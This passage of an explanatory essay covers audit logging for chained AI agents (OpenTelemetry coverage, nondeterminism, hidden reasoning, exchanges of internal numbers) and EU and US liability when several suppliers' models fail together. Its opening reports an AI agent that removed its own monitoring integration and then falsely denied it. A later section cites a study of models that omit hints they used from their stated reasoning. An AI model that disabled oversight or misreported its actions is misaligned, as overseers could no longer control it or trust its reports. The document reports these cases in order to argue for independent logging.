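An agent's own account can't replace such records, because it may be false. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring integration and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Separate software that the agents cannot change should write the log.

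### What an auditor needs, and what logging standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to record what their software does. Software that follows its conventions for language models and agents records each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, as a "span" with a start and end time, an identifier, and the identifier of the operation that started it. An auditor can use these identifiers to reconstruct the order of calls. The table compares what an auditor needs with the conventions as they stood in late 2025, when the project still classed them as in development.

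| Record | Why an auditor needs it | Covered by the conventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Each component's full input and output | To tell whether a component made an error or received it | Optional, off by default |
| Model version | To rerun the same model, since a supplier may change the model behind a name | Yes, as the supplier names it |
| Tool results | To see what an agent saw, since a website or database may have changed | Optional, off by default |
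| The orchestrator's choices | To tell a bad instruction from bad execution | Order of calls, but instructions only if text recording is on |
| Permissions and network access | To tell what an agent could do and what it was allowed to do | No standard field |
| Saved state | To correct one step and rerun the rest | No |

The conventions leave text out by default because it can take up a lot of space and contain personal data. With those settings, a log of Frau Meyer's call might show that the translation model ran before the booking agent and how long each took, but it would not include "halb drei" or "half three", which an auditor needs to find the error. GPT-4o found far fewer of the faulty steps in the TraceElephant logs when the inputs were missing.

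The conventions also allow a firm to store the text elsewhere, with stricter access, and keep only a reference in the log. If a firm can't keep the text, it could store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Suppose the translation model's supplier insists that it sent "half past two", and the booking agent's supplier insists that it received "half three". If both had stored hashes when the message passed between them, an auditor could check which text matches each hash, but couldn't recover a lost message from its hash alone.

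Firms often keep only a sample of their logs to save money. If five components in a chain each keep a random 10% of their records independently, a complete record survives for one run in 100,000. If the first component decides whether to keep a run's records and the others follow that decision, complete records survive for 10% of runs. OpenTelemetry supports this shared decision, but every supplier in the chain has to follow it. A supplier may also withhold its internal records, and whether it must hand them over is a legal question.

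An auditor may be unable to reproduce an output even if the prompt and model version were recorded. Horace He and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random word choice turned off and got 80 different answers. The server handled requests in batches of varying size, which changed the rounding in its calculations, and a tiny rounding difference could change a word. An auditor therefore needs the original output as well as the means to run the model again.

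Saved state is the hardest item to supply. It includes the agents' messages and memory, the files they have changed, and their position in the workflow. An auditor can't restore payments or outside websites, but can replay the recorded results as long as the agents make the same requests as before. After a repair, an agent may request a page it never opened in the original run, and the log will contain no result for it.

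### Hidden reasoning and exchanges of numbers

A log may also omit a model's reasoning because the supplier withholds it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers summaries of their newer models' reasoning and could return the full version only in encrypted form. Customers could send the encrypted version back to the model for its next step but couldn't read it.

Suppose an orchestrator tells a researcher to find a company's revenue for 2023 when the user asked for 2024. The log shows the wrong instruction. The orchestrator's reasoning might show whether it misread the question or thought the 2024 accounts had not yet been published. The fix for the first error is a better model or prompt, and the fix for the second is a tool that checks which accounts exist. A summary of the reasoning could easily leave out the detail needed to tell the two errors apart.

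Even a model's full reasoning would not be conclusive. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When the models evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Withholding the reasoning removes useful clues, but an auditor would need to test them with a repair or a rerun anyway.

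More information is missing from the records when models exchange internal numbers instead of text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) used a small trained network to convert the numbers that one model stores about the text it has read into a form that another model could use. This was about 3–5% more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast, so engineers have an incentive to adopt such methods.

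An auditor can still save the numbers and run the second model again. They can also correct the first model's input, have it produce new numbers, and see whether the final result changes. But nobody can read the numbers to check for mistakes, or correct one by hand as the crowdworkers did with lists of detected objects. Another model could turn the numbers into text, but the text might lose the detail that mattered, as Billa's decoded text apparently did for film reviews.

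Storage is a practical obstacle too. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each word fragment uses 131,072 bytes per fragment. A message of 1,000 fragments then takes up about 131 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes as text. The saved numbers are also useless without the exact models that produced and received them, so an auditor would need the suppliers to keep old versions available.

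The converting network can also fail. If the two models come from different suppliers, a third firm may have trained the converter. Even if both models work well with text, an error that appears only when they exchange numbers could come from the converter or from either model's use of it.

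## Legal responsibility when several suppliers' models are chained

A complete log of Frau Meyer's call would show that the translation model turned "halb drei" into "half three". But it wouldn't settle who should pay, because the model's maker had warned about clock times and the heating firm had switched off the read-back function. Who should pay also depends on duties, contracts and the kind of harm.

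### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion was an excuse. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole group, because that lets each member escape responsibility.

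Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing safeguards and a poor response to early reports contributed. Nissenbaum distinguished accountability, which concerns who must answer for a failure, from liability, or who must compensate the victim. She favoured strict liability for software, under which a producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if the producer took care.

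Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that when separate companies supply the parts, each can see only a limited distance along the chain, up to what they call its "accountability horizon". The heating firm might not know that its translation supplier relies on another company's model, and Frau Meyer would know even less.

### Software as a product

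The EU has chosen strict liability. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and counts its developer as a manufacturer.

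The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The first published text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December outside both the old rules and the new ones. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected the date in May.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive doesn't cover Frau Meyer's wasted afternoon either, though she may have a claim under her contract with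 the firm.

A model is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong output doesn't automatically make it defective. Even if an auditor proves that the recogniser transcribed a word incorrectly, its maker may reply that every recogniser makes some errors of this kind. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the translation model's maker couldn't rely on its warning alone.

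The directive excludes information, so there is also some doubt about what counts as a product in a chain of language models. A supplier might argue that a mistranslation is just wrong information. That argument seems weak when software acts on the translation directly, as the booking agent does, and stronger when a person reads it and decides what to do.

### Several manufacturers and one injured person

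A company that builds a product from other companies' components is liable for defects in the whole product, including those components. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

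A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the builder's instructions. This defence suits chains whose components all work correctly. If a chain loses a speaker's gender because it passes on only an English sentence, the chain's design is at fault, and only the company that designed it should be liable. The translation model's maker could try this defence too, by pointing out that the read-back function was disabled.

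No contract can limit what the injured person recovers. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves by contract, so a large model supplier may be able to leave most of it with a small customer. The European Parliament and Council also let the builder of a product agree in advance not to seek repayment from the maker of a software component, if that maker was a small enterprise when it launched the component.

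### Proof without a complete record

Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form others can understand, which matters when the raw evidence is millions of lines of logs.

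The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The second presumption includes products that lack a logging function required by law. It doesn't help when no law required a log.

Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. In a case about an AI system, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

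### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and seven that had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

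Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). At least four of the 27 countries have therefore adopted the rules, and others with bills already in parliament, such as the Netherlands and Slovakia, may have followed.

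The delays matter because a customer generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so the older rules remain the main basis for a claim until the national law changes. The new laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

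### Logs and suppliers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies to keep some of the records that a claimant would need, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

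An injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, counted from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. A firm that keeps logs for only six months could therefore lawfully delete the decisive one long before the person sues. The recorded events also need not include the full text that one component passed to the next.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under the same article, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. Article 53 also requires makers of general-purpose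 models to give documentation to companies that build on them.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies building on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Logs and supplier agreements, for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products under existing EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

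The later dates come from the "omnibus" amendments agreed in 2026. For almost a year, the new liability rules apply but the Act's logging duties don't. During that time, a missing log can't trigger the presumption of a defect unless another law required the log.

Regulators enforce the AI Act, and it gives an injured customer no general right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

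### Three suppliers and a missing transcript

Suppose the heating firm starts a new booking line in January 2027. The line combines a French company's recogniser, a translation model from a German company with twelve employees, and an American company's booking agent. The American company has an authorised representative in Ireland.

A customer calls to report that her carbon monoxide alarm has sounded. The calendar shows a routine service for the following week, so no engineer comes, and she ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her treatment and lost income cost €60,000. The firm kept the time of the call and the calendar entry, but nobody kept the recording, the transcript or the translation. Any of the three models could have dropped her mention of the alarm.

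| Possible defendant | What the customer must establish | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Heating firm | The booking line was defective and caused her injury | It sells repairs, not software |
| Maker of one of the models | That model was defective, made the line defective and so caused her injury | The error arose elsewhere, or the firm designed the line badly |
| American company's representative | The same as for the booking agent's maker | The same as for the booking agent's maker |

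The firm's defence is probably weak. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and it puts the product into service when it first uses it commercially. Januschewsky thinks an ordinary user of AI, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT, wouldn't count as a manufacturer, though existing rules would still cover errors in the letters.

The customer could ask the firm to disclose its contracts, settings, test results and any earlier complaints about missed alarms. She could ask each supplier for records of the call, the model version and error rates for safety-related words. The directive leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law, so she has a reason to sue all three suppliers even if she suspects only one. None of them can disclose a transcript that no longer exists, and the AI Act wouldn't have required a log,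 because a repair booking line is probably not a high-risk system. Even a system for sorting emergency calls, which the Act classes as high-risk, wouldn't need one until December 2027.

Her claim against the firm doesn't depend on finding the faulty model, because she can argue that a heating company's telephone line must not book a routine appointment when someone reports a carbon monoxide alarm. The court would still have to decide whether an engineer would have arrived in time, and could reduce her compensation if she had negligently stayed in the flat after the alarm sounded.

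The claims against the suppliers are harder. With no other evidence, each model has about a one-in-three chance of being the source of the error, and a court may not consider that "likely". All three claims could then fail, even though at least one of the models almost certainly made a mistake.

Tests might help identify the source of the error. Suppose the recogniser loses the words "carbon monoxide" in 6% of similar calls, and each of the other models loses the warning in 1%. If exactly one model erred, and errors are independent, there is about a 76% probability that it was the recogniser. To find the recogniser defective, the court would still have to decide whether losing such words in 6% of calls makes it less safe than people are entitled to expect.

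The final division depends on what the court finds. German law has traditionally divided such costs mainly by how far each party caused the damage, and its Civil Code defaults to equal shares. The table uses equal shares unless one supplier was clearly the cause.

| Court's finding | Who owes the customer €60,000 | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the firm is liable | The firm | The firm |
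| The firm and the recogniser's maker are liable, with unclear contributions | Either | €30,000 each |
| The translation model was clearly the cause | The firm or the model's maker | Mostly or entirely the model's maker |
| The same, but the firm waived repayment and pays the customer | The firm or the model's maker | The firm |
| The firm and all three makers are liable, and one maker is insolvent | Any of them | €20,000 for each of the other three |

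In the last case, equal shares would have been €15,000 each, but the solvent companies must cover the insolvent company's share, so the customer still receives the full €60,000.

### Developers and users in American courts

In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applications for employers. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success and alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the hiring decisions.

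In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but it means that a developer can't avoid such a claim just because its customer was the employer. The EU's directive wouldn't help Mobley, because it doesn't cover discrimination, though other European laws do.

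Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault, so the law doesn't settle disputes between suppliers.

American states also differ on whether one defendant must cover another's share. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in Florida in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. In August 2025, a jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that sum, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under joint and several liability, the claimants could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla.

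### Should suppliers be jointly liable?

The best argument for joint liability is that the injured customer has the least control over the records. The heating firm chose the models, could have tested them together and could have saved the transcript. If the customer had to identify the faulty model before anyone paid, a firm could defeat her claim by keeping no records. If each supplier owed only its own share, she would also lose part of her compensation whenever a supplier was insolvent.

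Joint liability also gives the firm a financial reason to keep better records, because once it has paid the €60,000, it needs evidence to recover anything from a supplier. If the firm expects one such claim every two years, and the intermediate text would let it recover the full amount half the time, keeping the text is worth about €15,000 a year. Storing it costs far less, though protecting the personal data in it would add to the expense.

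A component's supplier has less incentive to keep records, because missing records can make a claim against it harder to prove. A record may help a careful supplier show that its model worked correctly, but a supplier that expects to be at fault may prefer not to have one. The firm can require records in its contract if it has enough bargaining power.

A careful supplier may have to pay for another company's mistake. If a court accepts a one-in-three chance of a defect as "likely", it could presume all three models defective when only one was. The claimant would have an obvious reason to pursue the supplier with the most money, which would then have to recover the others' shares from companies that might be insolvent or abroad. Even a supplier that wins may face years of legal costs.

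The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, raised related concerns in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its opinion on the German government's bill. It expected higher costs for manufacturers, especially those that make components. It also thought the government had badly underestimated the work for courts by assuming that only 10% of cases would involve a disclosure request and that each request would take an average of 30 minutes. The Bundesrat still considered much of the reform a sensible response to new technology.

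The objection is much stronger for suppliers than for the company that builds the chain. Even under joint liability, a supplier is liable only if a court finds or presumes that its own component was defective. If courts require evidence pointing to a particular component before they presume a defect in it, most suppliers that take care will avoid liability, and the customer can still recover full damages from the builder. But if the builder is insolvent, requiring that evidence could leave the customer with nothing, and courts will have to decide whether the customer or the suppliers should bear that risk.
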